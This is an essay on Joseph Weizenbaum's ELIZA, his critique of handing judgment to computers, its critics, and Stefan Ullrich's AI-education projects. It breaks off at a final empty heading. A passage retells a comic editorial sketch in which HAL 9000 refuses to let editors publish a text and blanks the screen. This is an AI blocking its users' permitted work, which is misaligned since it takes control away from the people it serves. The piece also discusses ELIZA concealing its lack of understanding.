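# Stefan Ullrich on Joseph Weizenbaum's legacy and its relevance to today's AI

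## ELIZA and Ullrich's first meeting with Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist. He wrote the conversation program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, and later *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book about tasks people should not give to computers. Stefan Ullrich, a German computer scientist and philosopher more than fifty years younger, met him as a student in Berlin and later led a research group at the institute named after Weizenbaum. Ullrich sees him as a critic of society whose warnings still hold. His writings on the subject are few, short and mostly in German. He wrote the main ones with Andrea Knaut, a professor of computer science at HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences. His account of the meeting only makes sense to someone who knows how ELIZA works.

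Weizenbaum grew up in Berlin as the son of a Jewish master furrier. In January 1936, when he was thirteen, the family fled Nazi Germany and settled in Detroit. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he studied mathematics there, interrupted his studies to serve in a military weather unit during the war, and helped build a computer at Wayne University. He then worked for General Electric on a system for processing bank cheques. In 1963 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he became a full professor in 1970. The philosopher Rafael Capurro, in FIfF-Kommunikation's *100 Jahre Joseph Weizenbaum* (2022), writes that Weizenbaum turned against much of his own field in the decade after ELIZA because psychiatrists had taken the program seriously and computers had played a part in the Vietnam War. In 1984 Weizenbaum co-founded FIfF, the German association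 of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, whose journal published Capurro's article. He returned to Berlin in 1996 and died in 2008.

Ullrich came from Stuttgart and, by his own account, cared more about getting away from home than about what he studied. At Humboldt University in Berlin he joined Wolfgang Coy's group in informatics and society, the German academic field that studies the social effects and responsibilities of computer science. Until then he had thought computer science was a training course in programming. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, he has a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in computer science, with a dissertation on the technical foundations of the public use of reason. He led the group "Responsibility and the Internet of Things" until September 2022 and is now an associate researcher at the institute. The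 same biography lists him as coordinator of digital education at the AI Ideas Workshop, a German environment ministry initiative that helps civil society use AI for environmental protection. That work has been on hold since 2023, when he began standing in for a professor of media aesthetics at Leuphana University in Lüneburg. A 2026 team list from Leuphana does not include him, so that post may have ended. He is an active member of FIfF and, according to the Prototype Fund, also sits on the board of the Bits & Bäume conference.

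### How ELIZA answers

A user of ELIZA typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer at MIT, and the computer typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) separates the general program, which handles text, from the script, a list of keywords and rules that the program reads as data. Anyone could write a new script, and versions existed in Welsh and German. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk by restating what they said.

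Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. In almost any other kind of conversation, a partner who knew nothing about the world would quickly reveal it.

The program scans each sentence from left to right for keywords. As it scans, it swaps certain words one for one, such as "you" for "I" and "my" for "your", regardless of context. It also compares the ranks that the script assigns to the keywords. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", where both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If "I" ranked higher, the reply might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind, so the script ranks that word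 higher, and the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of.

Each keyword has a list of patterns, and each pattern has a list of reply templates. Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, works through the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. The scan finds one keyword, "you", and swaps it. The stored sentence now reads "I are very helpful".
2. The program tries the first pattern listed under "you", which is `(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)`. The zeros stand for any number of words, including none. The pattern does not fit.
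3. It tries the second, `(0 I ARE 0)`, which fits and cuts the sentence into four pieces: an empty one, "I", "are", and "very helpful".
4. The first template for this pattern is "What makes you think I am 4". The program puts the fourth piece in place of the number and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records which template it has used. The next sentence that fits the pattern gets the next template, "Does it please you to believe I am 4", and so on around the list.

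The meaning of "helpful" plays no part in any of this. "You are very triangular" would go through in exactly the same way.

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program either gives a stock reply that fits after anything (the paper's examples are "Please go on", "That's very interesting" and "I see") or draws on a small memory. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program saves a reworded copy of that sentence for later. The most impressive moment in the paper's sample conversation comes from this memory. The user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend "made you come here". The script had no rule for "bullies", so the program fell back on a sentence from the beginning of the conversation, which made the reply look like a therapist's insight.

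Weizenbaum never published ELIZA's code, so for decades outsiders had to rely on the paper and on imitations for the details. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report finding a printout in his MIT archive that contained a nearly complete version of the program and an early version of DOCTOR. They got it running on an emulation of the original computer.

### What alarmed Weizenbaum

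Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from the 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret each other in conversation, not as a chatbot. Weizenbaum was already interested in illusion in 1962, when he published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article about a program for a board game. According to Berry, he proposed in it that such a program's success could be measured by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by how long they stayed fooled.

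So Weizenbaum expected people to be taken in. He also expected the effect to wear off once they saw how the program worked and thought "I could have written that", and he wrote the 1966 paper partly to bring that about. But he also reported that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He warned that if so little machinery could create an illusion of understanding, it could perhaps create an illusion of judgment too, and "a certain danger lurks there".

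Weizenbaum's alarm seems to have grown slowly. In a 1967 follow-up article, quoted in a press essay preserved on The Mail Archive, he described how his secretary asked for some time with ELIZA and soon asked him to leave the room. At the time, he presented the story as a sign of the program's success, but by 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking".

In *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, Floyd (2023), a computer scientist who knew Weizenbaum from the early 1970s and had watched people use DOCTOR at Stanford, describes three reactions to the program that shocked him. Users confided secrets to it and attributed human qualities to it. Many people thought it could grow into a general solution to the understanding of language. Practising psychotherapists believed that an improved DOCTOR could automate their work. The last reaction is the strangest. Weizenbaum had chosen the role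 of a therapist for convenience, since a therapist can keep a conversation going without displaying any knowledge, and these practitioners mistook that convenience for an account of their work.

The term "ELIZA effect" now describes people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies read as if it understood. The original evidence for it is anecdotal. Weizenbaum did not report how many subjects he had, how many were hard to convince, or for how long. In the 1966 paper, he proposed proper experiments and asked, among other things, how much depends on what the subjects hear about the program beforehand.

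### The elderly man at the Turing event

In the centenary issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, which he and Knaut edited, Ullrich describes how he first met Weizenbaum. He was a student of about twenty and had organised his first event for Coy's group, an evening on Alan Turing's life and work. Over a glass of wine, he started talking to an elderly man who spoke German with a funny American accent and knew a surprising amount about computers for someone his age. Ullrich guessed that the man was well over seventy, perhaps nearly eighty, which would put the evening at around 2000.

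Ullrich explained the dangers of surveillance to the man, warned him about our fatal dependence on technology, and recommended ethical guidelines for its design. After each sentence, the man replied that this was very interesting and asked him to say more.

Ullrich realised only years later that the man was Weizenbaum and had been playing "a kind of live version of ELIZA" with him. He supposes that Weizenbaum found it amusing to hear an indignant twenty-year-old hold forth on problems that Weizenbaum had been discussing in public for decades.

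Ullrich leaves the comparison there, but the script allows a closer one. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum suggests "That's very interesting" as one of the stock replies to sentences without a keyword. The closest wording in the published DOCTOR script is "That's quite interesting", the last resort for sentences with "I" that fit no other pattern. Two of the script's replies begin with "Tell me more about", one about the user's family and one about feelings. The old man's line thus joins a filler to a prompt and can follow any sentence, so it functions as an ELIZA stock reply.

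ELIZA types a stock reply when it finds nothing in the sentence to work with, but Weizenbaum had followed every word and could have answered each point with a lecture. Ullrich underestimated how much Weizenbaum understood, whereas ELIZA's users had overestimated the program's understanding. Neither Ullrich nor the users could have discovered their mistake from the replies, because a listener who understood nothing could give the same ones as a listener who had heard it all before. Weizenbaum had written in 1966 that keeping a conversation going does not prove understanding, and that the crucial test is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, which Ullrich never gave him the chance to do.

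The story is weak evidence about Weizenbaum. It is one man's memory, some twenty years old and told for laughs in a birthday issue, and the wording of the famous reply differs slightly between the title and the text. It is more useful for understanding Ullrich's interest. At the meeting, he told Weizenbaum several of Weizenbaum's own warnings from the 1970s, believing they would be new to him. Ullrich calls the meeting one of his main reasons for wanting to celebrate the centenary, and goes on to ask which of the warnings from that decade still apply, who has developed them further, and how the old texts strike people who graduated after Weizenbaum's death.

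### An editorial by machines

The editorial that Knaut and Ullrich wrote for the same issue begins with a comic dialogue set in the memory of an ordinary home computer. ELIZA chairs what sounds like a self-help group. The other members are HAL 9000, the computer from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*; Wolfram Alpha, a question-answering service; and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after sixteen hours in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. The two editors listen in, admit that they still need a text for their editorial, and ask whether ELIZA could say something about Weizenbaum.

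ELIZA cannot say who Weizenbaum was, because its few lines of code contain nothing about him. Tay's reply offers to ask around on social media and requests Weizenbaum's religion, described as important for the research. Wolfram Alpha gives his dates, his chair at MIT and his reputation as one of the fathers of artificial intelligence. This is a fair database entry, but it omits the thirty years he spent criticising the field.

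Then the machines offer to write the whole editorial together, and the editors gladly accept. A magnificent text appears on the screen. The editors are about to *guttenbergen* it, a verb that puns on the printer Gutenberg and on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the German minister who resigned in 2011 over a plagiarised doctoral thesis. Before they can, HAL says it is sorry but cannot allow that. The screen goes black a few hours before the deadline, and ELIZA asks the editors how they are feeling and whether they would like to talk about it. The real editorial follows, in the editors' own voice.

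The editors in the sketch fail because they have written nothing themselves and have let a machine decide whether the text appears. The machines' writing is not the problem, since the lost text was excellent. Through the pun on Guttenberg, the sketch also shows that the editors were about to put their names to work they had not done. It would be a mistake to draw a theory of authorship from a sketch like this. Some of what the editors then write could hardly have come from its characters, such as the statement that everyone who builds or uses IT systems should have to read *Computer Power and Human Reason*, or that they had met Weizenbaum.

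The editors probably wrote the scene with older machines in mind, though a reader in 2026 will easily take it for satire on ChatGPT. It features no large language model, and the issue is dated December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. A web search found no statement by Ullrich on large language models.

### ELIZA and today's chatbots

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks and don't use a list of keywords and templates as ELIZA did. A neural network is in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run enormous quantities of text through it and adjust the numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. To reply, the system uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one,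 adds it to the text and repeats. ELIZA, by contrast, discarded each sentence after answering it, apart from the few in its memory.

Floyd points out that specialists could explain ELIZA's behaviour satisfactorily, whereas not even the most experienced observer could write ChatGPT alone or trace one of its answers back to rules. This is the important difference for Weizenbaum's argument, because he had relied on people losing their awe once they looked at the rules. Someone who learns how a language model works today may well end up more impressed.

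The two kinds of system are similar on the surface because both present the user with a character. Berry suspects that the ability to create such personas led OpenAI to choose the chat format for ChatGPT. How a company introduces the character also matters. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a study in which some participants watched less than five minutes of videos about language models, while a baseline group watched none. All of them then rated the mental capacities of such systems, including understanding how others are feeling. Presenting the models as companions changed the capacities that people attributed to them. This bears on the question Weizenbaum raised in 1966 about what subjects hear beforehand, because part of the ELIZA effect comes from how the machine is introduced.

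Much of Weizenbaum's lesson about understanding no longer holds for today's far more capable chatbots. They draw valid conclusions from what users tell them, often through long chains of reasoning in mathematics or programming, and so pass the test that Weizenbaum set. Someone who says that a chatbot understood the question is therefore not making the same mistake as ELIZA's users.

A system trained on human writing can produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it feels anything. Experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious, or find the evidence inconclusive. But *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) leaves open when it is irrational to believe they are, and notes that people who call a chatbot conscious may be expressing quite different states of mind. Weizenbaum's phrase about delusional thinking was probably too sweeping even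 for ELIZA's users, some of whom may just have enjoyed a private conversation with the program.

Weizenbaum's point about credibility has lasted best. In 1966 he observed that people were increasingly making important decisions based on computer output, and that the person responsible must keep judging how far to believe it. This was fairly easy with ELIZA, since a few minutes of stubborn questioning would expose it. A system that is usually right is harder to judge, because its users get out of the habit of checking. When Floyd tested ChatGPT in 2023, she found precise answers mixed with misinformation and no indication of where the system's competence ended. Models have improved much since then, but they still make mistakes in the same confident tone. ELIZA was designed mainly to conceal what it had failed to understand, as it did whenever it typed "Please go on". Weizenbaum had already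 seen that a more serious successor would have to show users where its understanding stopped.

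## Handing questions and judgments to machines

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, a 1972 essay in *Science*, Weizenbaum begins by making fun of the usual way of writing about this subject. The typical author lists the good things computers have done and perhaps adds that society would have collapsed without them. The author then warns of dangers, usually the loss of privacy or unemployment, and shows that clever technology can take care of them. Finally, the author asks for more money for computer research and hints that only computer scientists can protect the world from computers.

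Fifty years later, FIfF's journal reprinted the essay with a short commentary. Knaut and Ullrich (2022), in *Joseph Weizenbaum: On the Impact of the Computer on Society, 1972*, open with "Ertappt!" ("Caught!"). They admit that, coming from the informatics and society school, they have written texts with exactly this structure. The critical part was longer because they still find many developments completely daft. But they say they cannot put it so casually, and must instead note with dismay that computer science has moved from funding research to researching funding.

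Weizenbaum's own argument in the essay starts from the side effects of inventions. The microscope let people see microorganisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease. Most people had until then believed that illness was a punishment from God, so the microscope also helped to weaken the Church's authority, which nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen. Weizenbaum expected the computer to change people's image of themselves just as indirectly, and he thought the change had begun. A colleague had called the brain "merely a meat machine", and Herbert Simon, a senior American computer scientist, had written that man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". Anyone who accepts the question of whether people are machines ends up arguing about what computers can do in principle. Weizenbaum preferred to reject the question and asked instead how one would insult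 a machine.

Weizenbaum also had a more practical worry about the huge systems that teams of programmers spent years patching together for the government and the military, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. Most of the programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. Nobody then knew the rules by which a system reached its results, and nobody dared change it for fear of breaking it. When Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments with "it is written", his son could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense, and Weizenbaum concluded that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

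### Judgment and calculation

*Computer Power and Human Reason* is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation means deriving a result by rule. One of the book's examples, recounted by the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), is Newton's method for finding square roots. To find the root of 2, one starts with a guess of 1, divides 2 by the guess, and averages the guess and the result to get 1.5. Repeating these steps with 1.5 gives 1.4167, and another round gives 1.41422, which is almost exact. Someone who had never heard of square roots could follow these instructions.

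Judgment means deciding in the light of values and experience. Weizenbaum (1976) gives the example of a surgeon in *A Response to John McCarthy*, his answer to a critic. A surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh, but should still see a whole person. No rule determines the right distance, and surgeons who get it wrong may eventually see everyone, including themselves, as objects.

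Weizenbaum objected to instrumental reason rather than to calculation itself. He took the idea from the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who used it to mean reasoning only about the means to a given end without asking whether the end is good. Weizenbaum's book illustrates this with a story, summarised in the University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had accepted the military's question of how best to achieve its aim and answered it competently.

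At the end of chapter 8, which Capurro quotes in his centenary article, Weizenbaum writes that the relevant issues about computers and minds are ethical, and that questions beginning with "can" will not settle them. The limits of computer use are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". He then gives a different kind of reason: "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

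In their editorial for the centenary issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Knaut and Ullrich give two reasons why the book should be required reading for everyone who designs, builds, runs or uses IT systems. It opens with a clear explanation of the theory of computability, and the later chapters set out the main arguments against a shift in society's values from human judgment to calculation. Even Lederberg, who attacks much of the book in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the early chapters would make a "peerless" introduction to Turing's work for lay readers. (Joshua Lederberg was a geneticist at Stanford. His review appeared with two others, by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Bruce Buchanan, in a November 1976 volume of the *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports*.) The second reason probably explains why Knaut and Ullrich include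 users, since educating programmers is not enough if values are shifting across a whole society.

### Sarasin's case against the book

Sarasin reread the whole book more than forty years after the German edition appeared and found it sweeping, contradictory and backward-looking. Weizenbaum insists that computers understand nothing and follow only the logic people give them, yet he also credits them with power over reason. Sarasin thinks this power exists only because people project it onto the machine. He adds that Weizenbaum gave no proof that ELIZA had deluded anyone. He also finds Weizenbaum's surprise a little feigned, since Weizenbaum had built the program to deceive and lent it a professor's authority.

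The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, because people can let a horoscope run their lives even though it understands nothing. Sarasin's objection about the word "autonomous" is stronger. In the 1972 essay, an autonomous machine is just one that runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, as a clock does. It doesn't follow that people lose their own autonomy by relying on such machines, and Weizenbaum never properly explains why they would. Sarasin also sees no reason why people should surrender their judgment to a tool merely because they don't understand how it works, since that is true of many tools. But someone who can't explain how a refrigerator works can easily tell whether the milk is cold. The systems that worried Weizenbaum left users much less to check, because they supplied the criteria for a decision along with the result.

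Much of Sarasin's essay concerns what Weizenbaum overlooked. In 1972 Alan Kay, at a Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, described a flat, notebook-sized computer for children, and he and Adele Goldberg later tested easy-to-use machines with 250 children. Activists in California wanted small, cheap computers as a counterweight to the machines of large companies and the state. Weizenbaum went on writing about "the computer" as if there were only one kind, and he often meant only artificial intelligence. He cited the first atomic bomb as proof that large projects could do without computers, but left out the many human calculators, mostly women, who did the arithmetic. Computers have since spared people much of this drudgery.

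All of this is strong evidence against the book's description of computing in the 1970s. The book has done somewhat better as a forecast than Sarasin allows, because the most capable AI systems now run in large data centres that a few companies control, and personal devices often only give people access to them.

Sarasin's last group of objections concerns nostalgia. Weizenbaum held that the clock had impoverished human life by replacing direct experience, and that art and literature had lost their function wherever a computer could not process them. Sarasin finds the first idea typical of conservative cultural criticism and the second implausible. He also points out that Weizenbaum was not a lone dissenter, since attacks on the machine age were bestsellers by 1970. But he concedes that the book's warning that people cannot want an artificial intelligence to overtake them is in principle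 still timely. This claim is normative, so it can hold even if Weizenbaum's reasoning for it does not.

### Who asks the questions

Knaut and Ullrich's commentary, which is much shorter than the book, begins with a computer scientist who cares only about performance. He simulates a real problem and treats the fact that the simulation runs as a source of knowledge, without noticing that he only recognises what he already knew and comprehends nothing. Knaut and Ullrich then extend the criticism to science in general. They write that researchers now break reality down into processes and components and try to understand it from data alone, so that simulation and description replace theory.

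The claim that computers recognise only what is already known does not hold today, and it had already failed in 1996. That year EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture since the 1930s, so the result was not already known. The AI proofs of 2026 are further counterexamples. The objection that such proofs were already implicit in the axioms would apply equally to every human proof.

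Weizenbaum's essay holds up better under this test than the commentary does. In 1972 he praised Mathlab, a program that he said commanded more applied mathematics than many applied mathematicians. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks one of its results is wrong must be disagreeing with a mathematical theory, and can say which. Similarly, anyone who doubts the Robbins proof can look for a step that does not follow from those before it. Weizenbaum's claim about simulation is narrower than the commentary's version. His example was a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and he argued that the resemblance explained nothing about paranoia. A model still has to be judged by the theory behind it, even when the simulation runs well.

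Knaut and Ullrich write that the ability to ask questions is essential to human beings, and that Weizenbaum saw people handing this informational sovereignty (*informationelle Hoheit*) over to computer systems. They quote his line "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers". He had explained it with the large data banks of his day. He thought people were right to feel threatened by them, but they then discussed what "electronic wizardry" would make the data banks safe. They no longer asked "Do we need these things?", and so no longer considered not building them.

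Knaut and Ullrich add that society has now completed the handover. They give no evidence for this, though a single page may not leave room for any. The claim also fits awkwardly with the essay, because Weizenbaum thought that the belief in an unstoppable technology was what made people powerless, and he ended by insisting that they could still ask human questions.

In the last step, the calculating way of thinking of a technological elite becomes the dominant force in society. Its members use other metaphors and eventually speak another language, so the rest of society can no longer talk to them. Weizenbaum was more cautious. He thought that the ideas of programming could enrich many fields, and would divide society only if they became the dominant way of thinking and remained confined to certain classes. Sarasin complains that the book lacks this point, which the sociologist Daniel Bell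 had made in 1973, and instead offers a lurid portrait of compulsive programmers with burning eyes. The 1972 essay partly fills the gap. The language barrier is lower now because anyone can instruct a chatbot in ordinary German or English, but this doesn't give people ownership of the systems or a say in how developers train them.

### An oath to refuse

Knaut and Ullrich conclude that computer scientists, researchers who rely on digital tools and entrepreneurs who believe in data should have begun to restrain themselves long ago. They propose a professional "Weizenbaum oath", as the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker had done in *Responsible Software Engineering* (2020). Following design steps and test criteria would not be enough to fulfil it. Those who take the oath must also be ready to reject some software from the beginning, and must honestly ask "Do we really need this?" rather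 than "How do we make it safe?", and "Is it good?" rather than "Will it work?". These questions come almost word for word from the 1972 essay. The commentary begins with the word "Ertappt" and ends with the same word as a question.

The "and not" makes more sense as a rule about order than as a literal instruction. Whether people need the software should be asked before how to make it safe, because a team that begins with safety has already decided to build. Taken literally, the phrase would be reckless, since somebody has to make the software safe if people do need it.

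The 1976 reviewers had doubts about leaving such decisions to conscience. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, remarked that it is not very reassuring to learn that someone has consulted his conscience, since nobody else knows what it tells him. He was also disturbed that Weizenbaum, writing about dangerous research, asked why a refusal needed explaining. The public and its representatives can't make informed decisions if scientists don't give their reasons. An oath would therefore do more good if those who refused a project also had to explain why.

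The Polish writer Stanisław Lem went further in a 1980 review that Sarasin quotes, arguing that the dangers lay in global power structures and that appeals to scientists' conscience distracted from them. This is a serious difficulty for the oath, because an employer can usually replace one engineer who refuses. Weizenbaum called the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway "thoroughly immoral". That answers an engineer who makes the excuse, but it doesn't address Lem's objection. The proposal is also somewhat ironic, because an oath for computer professionals makes them the guardians of the world against computers, an idea Weizenbaum had mocked in his caricature.

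Lederberg doubted that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous, and he has proved largely right about speech recognition. In 1972 Weizenbaum asked whether it would not mainly be used to spy on private conversations. Lederberg agreed that it might make wiretapping irresistible, but thought it could also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Both uses are now possible on a large scale, and deaf people also read live captions, so a strict test of "Do we need this?" in 1972 might easily have given the wrong answer.

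Knaut and Ullrich don't apply their questions to a particular system, so the hurricane forecasting example here is this report's own. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's path and strength using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, alongside older kinds of model. Officials rely on these forecasts when they decide whether to evacuate a coast.

The need for storm-forecasting software is fairly clear, because people wanted earlier warnings long before anyone offered it. Whether it is good depends more on how officials use it. Once a model has a better record on storm paths than the forecasters, a forecaster who overrules it on the path will probably be wrong more often than right, so insisting on human judgment there could lead to deaths. People still have to decide when to order an evacuation, how many false alarms to accept, and who will pick up residents without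 cars. A better forecast helps with these decisions but does not settle them. Officials would give up something important if they let a fixed threshold in the model's output trigger the evacuation order and stopped considering these questions.

Such a model learns from records of past weather, so nobody can dispute its forecast by disputing a theory, as a Mathlab user could. But Lederberg had suggested another check for programs too complex for anyone to write out in detail, which was to treat each one as an experiment and trust it only as far as experience bears it out. A hurricane forecast can be checked this way within days. Weizenbaum's questions are more urgent for a program that advises a bank to refuse a loan, because that advice mostly can't be checked, since nobody finds out whether the rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

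### "Can" and "ought"

Buchanan reduces the book to three propositions. The first is that we must not cause anyone to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture every part of human experience. The third is that it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of and empathy for such problems. This conclusion depends on the second proposition, which is a claim about what machines can't do. Buchanan also finds the first proposition slippery, since it is sometimes good to treat people as anonymous, as in voting.

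McCarthy likewise took the book to say that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied by quoting page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound on" a computer's intelligence. He claimed instead that a computer gets to know the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must always remain alien to some human affairs. Lederberg dismissed most of Weizenbaum's predictions about AI as personal faith, but he found this argument persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human.

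A language model has learned far more about human life from its training text than any program could in 1976, but it has had no childhood and no family. That lack of experience doesn't by itself rule out any particular task. Judges who have never been poor decide cases about poverty, sometimes well. Anyone who wants to keep a machine from making a decision has to show what the missing experience would have contributed to it.

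Weizenbaum's sentence about wisdom in chapter 8 uses the word "now" twice, presumably on purpose. There is no agreed test of wisdom, so a person who thinks that today's chatbots give wise advice could accept the sentence and still give them tasks that require wisdom. Some of his other statements set permanent limits on what computers can do. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, reports his view that the problem of understanding language had no general solution, because everyday talk depends so much on context. Chatbots now cope with everyday talk very well. In a 1985 interview, which Today in Science History quotes at second hand, he said that computers "cannot, in principle, ask value laden questions". This is now false if it refers to what appears on the screen. Some of his admirers still base arguments on such limits. Fuchs-Kittowski, in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction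 of Reason*, wrote in 2023 that computers cannot understand or feel and therefore cannot do many things that people do. In Knaut and Ullrich's commentary, only the passage on simulation depends on a claim of this kind.

The rest of the argument does not depend on limits to what machines can do. According to *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (Loeb, 2021), Weizenbaum thought the proper question was whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could. He disagreed with McCarthy most sharply about psychotherapy by machine. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures", and that patients of a machine would learn to see themselves as mere objects. He offered no evidence for this prediction about patients. Lederberg sensibly asked whether ELIZA's users had really been confused, or had found some use in the conversation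 while knowing that they were talking to themselves. Researchers could study this today with people who confide in chatbots.

Around 2000, in the conversation that Pörksen published as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum rejected the comforting idea that people could take pride in whatever machines still failed to do, because it made the machine the measure of the human being. He called debating technical feasibility with AI's enthusiasts "a losing game", though he should have followed this advice more consistently himself.

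The question of responsibility also doesn't depend on the limits of machines. Berry notes that the autonomy of AI systems raises new questions of liability, insurance and fairness. Weizenbaum's critics largely agreed with him about responsibility. In a March 1976 draft of his review, Lederberg (1976) wrote that people who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may result. He later revised it, partly because of Weizenbaum's comments, according to a message Weizenbaum (1976) sent Buchanan that September. In the published version he warns instead against the "lazy delegation" of moral decisions to machines. Buchanan wanted programs that could show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that the manager who used them could accept responsibility for the result.

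## Teaching the public how AI works

Ullrich's practical work starts with people, including those who are affected by a system's results but never use it, whereas Buchanan demanded more of programs.

Ullrich's Weizenbaum Institute profile gives the reasoning for teaching the public about AI in its description of "Artificial Intelligence for Good and for All", a project from 2022 to 2023. The description calls AI "the Rorschach test of our time". In a Rorschach test, people say what they see in inkblots, and their answers reveal more about them than about the ink. On this view, society reads its wishes and worries into AI in the same way. The description also cites three computer pioneers, Weizenbaum, the American Grace Hopper and the Austrian Heinz Zemanek, who warned early that people must keep informational sovereignty over their devices. For Ullrich, this means control over the devices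 and over what their output means.

Ullrich argues that education is a central issue for AI. When a complex system outputs a number, somebody has to put it in context and interpret it, which takes a basic understanding of how the system works. The systems also affect people who don't operate them, so everyone affected needs this understanding.

The inkblot comparison was fairer in 2022 than it is now. An inkblot does nothing, whatever people see in it, but today's AI systems write software and prove theorems, so some of the hopes and fears are about what the systems do. The argument about numbers still holds, but it does not show that understanding a system gives people control over it. A rejected loan applicant does not get the loan by understanding exactly how the bank's program calculated her score. Her understanding helps her object, but only if somebody at the bank has to listen.

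### Matchboxes and dragons

The Turing Bus, which Ullrich helped to devise, toured Germany from 2018 to 2020 with workshops on computing and its effects on society. The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) and the Open Knowledge Foundation organised it, and the federal research ministry paid for it. Knaut was one of its two project leaders in 2019. The bus made free visits to schools, youth clubs and open workshops in rural areas. According to the society's flyer for the 2019 tour, *Mit dem Turing-Bus durch die Informatik-Galaxis*, the bus was for people aged 15 to 19.

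In one 90-minute session, participants built a learning machine from matchboxes and coloured buttons. They modelled it on MENACE, which the British researcher Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each matchbox stands for one position on the board and contains beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a win, the operator adds more beads of the colours played to the boxes used, and after a loss removes the beads that were played. Good moves therefore become more likely, and after enough games the machine plays well without being given a strategy.

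In another session of the same length, participants collected their own data with sensors and small computers and saw what damage a poor dataset can do. In shorter sessions they re-enacted the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers, or discussed an ethical case from computing. At the first stop of 2019, in Fürstenberg, pupils could also learn to program a chatbot. In the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Bildungsprojekt „Turing-Bus“ bringt Informatik in den ländlichen Raum* (2019), Knaut says that pupils see AI much more realistically once they program it themselves. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Turing-Bus besucht Niedersachsen, NRW und Rheinland-Pfalz im September* (2019) gives the organisers' aim as "digital maturity" for everyone.

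Knaut's claim is plausible, and a short questionnaire before and after each visit could have tested it. A search found no evaluation of the Turing Bus, only the organisers' remark that the early stops had been very popular.

"Artificial Intelligence for Good and for All" was supposed to include an evaluation. Together with the Weizenbaum Institute's Methods Lab and the AI Ideas Workshop, Ullrich planned workshops for people from different disciplines. They would learn about AI by making something with it, and would use it to understand complicated data, for example from environmental science. The team hoped to run them at the institute's 2023 conference or at Berlin Science Week that November. No results have turned up, nor has any evidence that the workshops took place.

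*Discourse, Data, and Dragons* (Ullrich, 2024) announced Ullrich's game for 6 to 12 players as a workshop at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The players have limited time to come up with their own ideas for fighting species extinction, marine pollution and climate catastrophe. Each has personal goals and biases, so they must keep renegotiating what to do. They have sensors, small computers, pens and paper, and may communicate only in machine-readable form. Players who want AI can play mini-games that imitate it without a computer.

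The game's restriction on communication is a clever way to teach the limits of measurement. A player who notices that a stream smells wrong must turn this into something a machine could read, and will probably find that no sensor on the table measures smell. Ullrich writes that we can only measure what is measurable and worth the effort of measuring. Players learn this by losing information they wanted to pass on, and are likely to remember it better than if they had heard it in a lecture. There seem to be no published results for the game either.

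### What a bird detector can tell its owner

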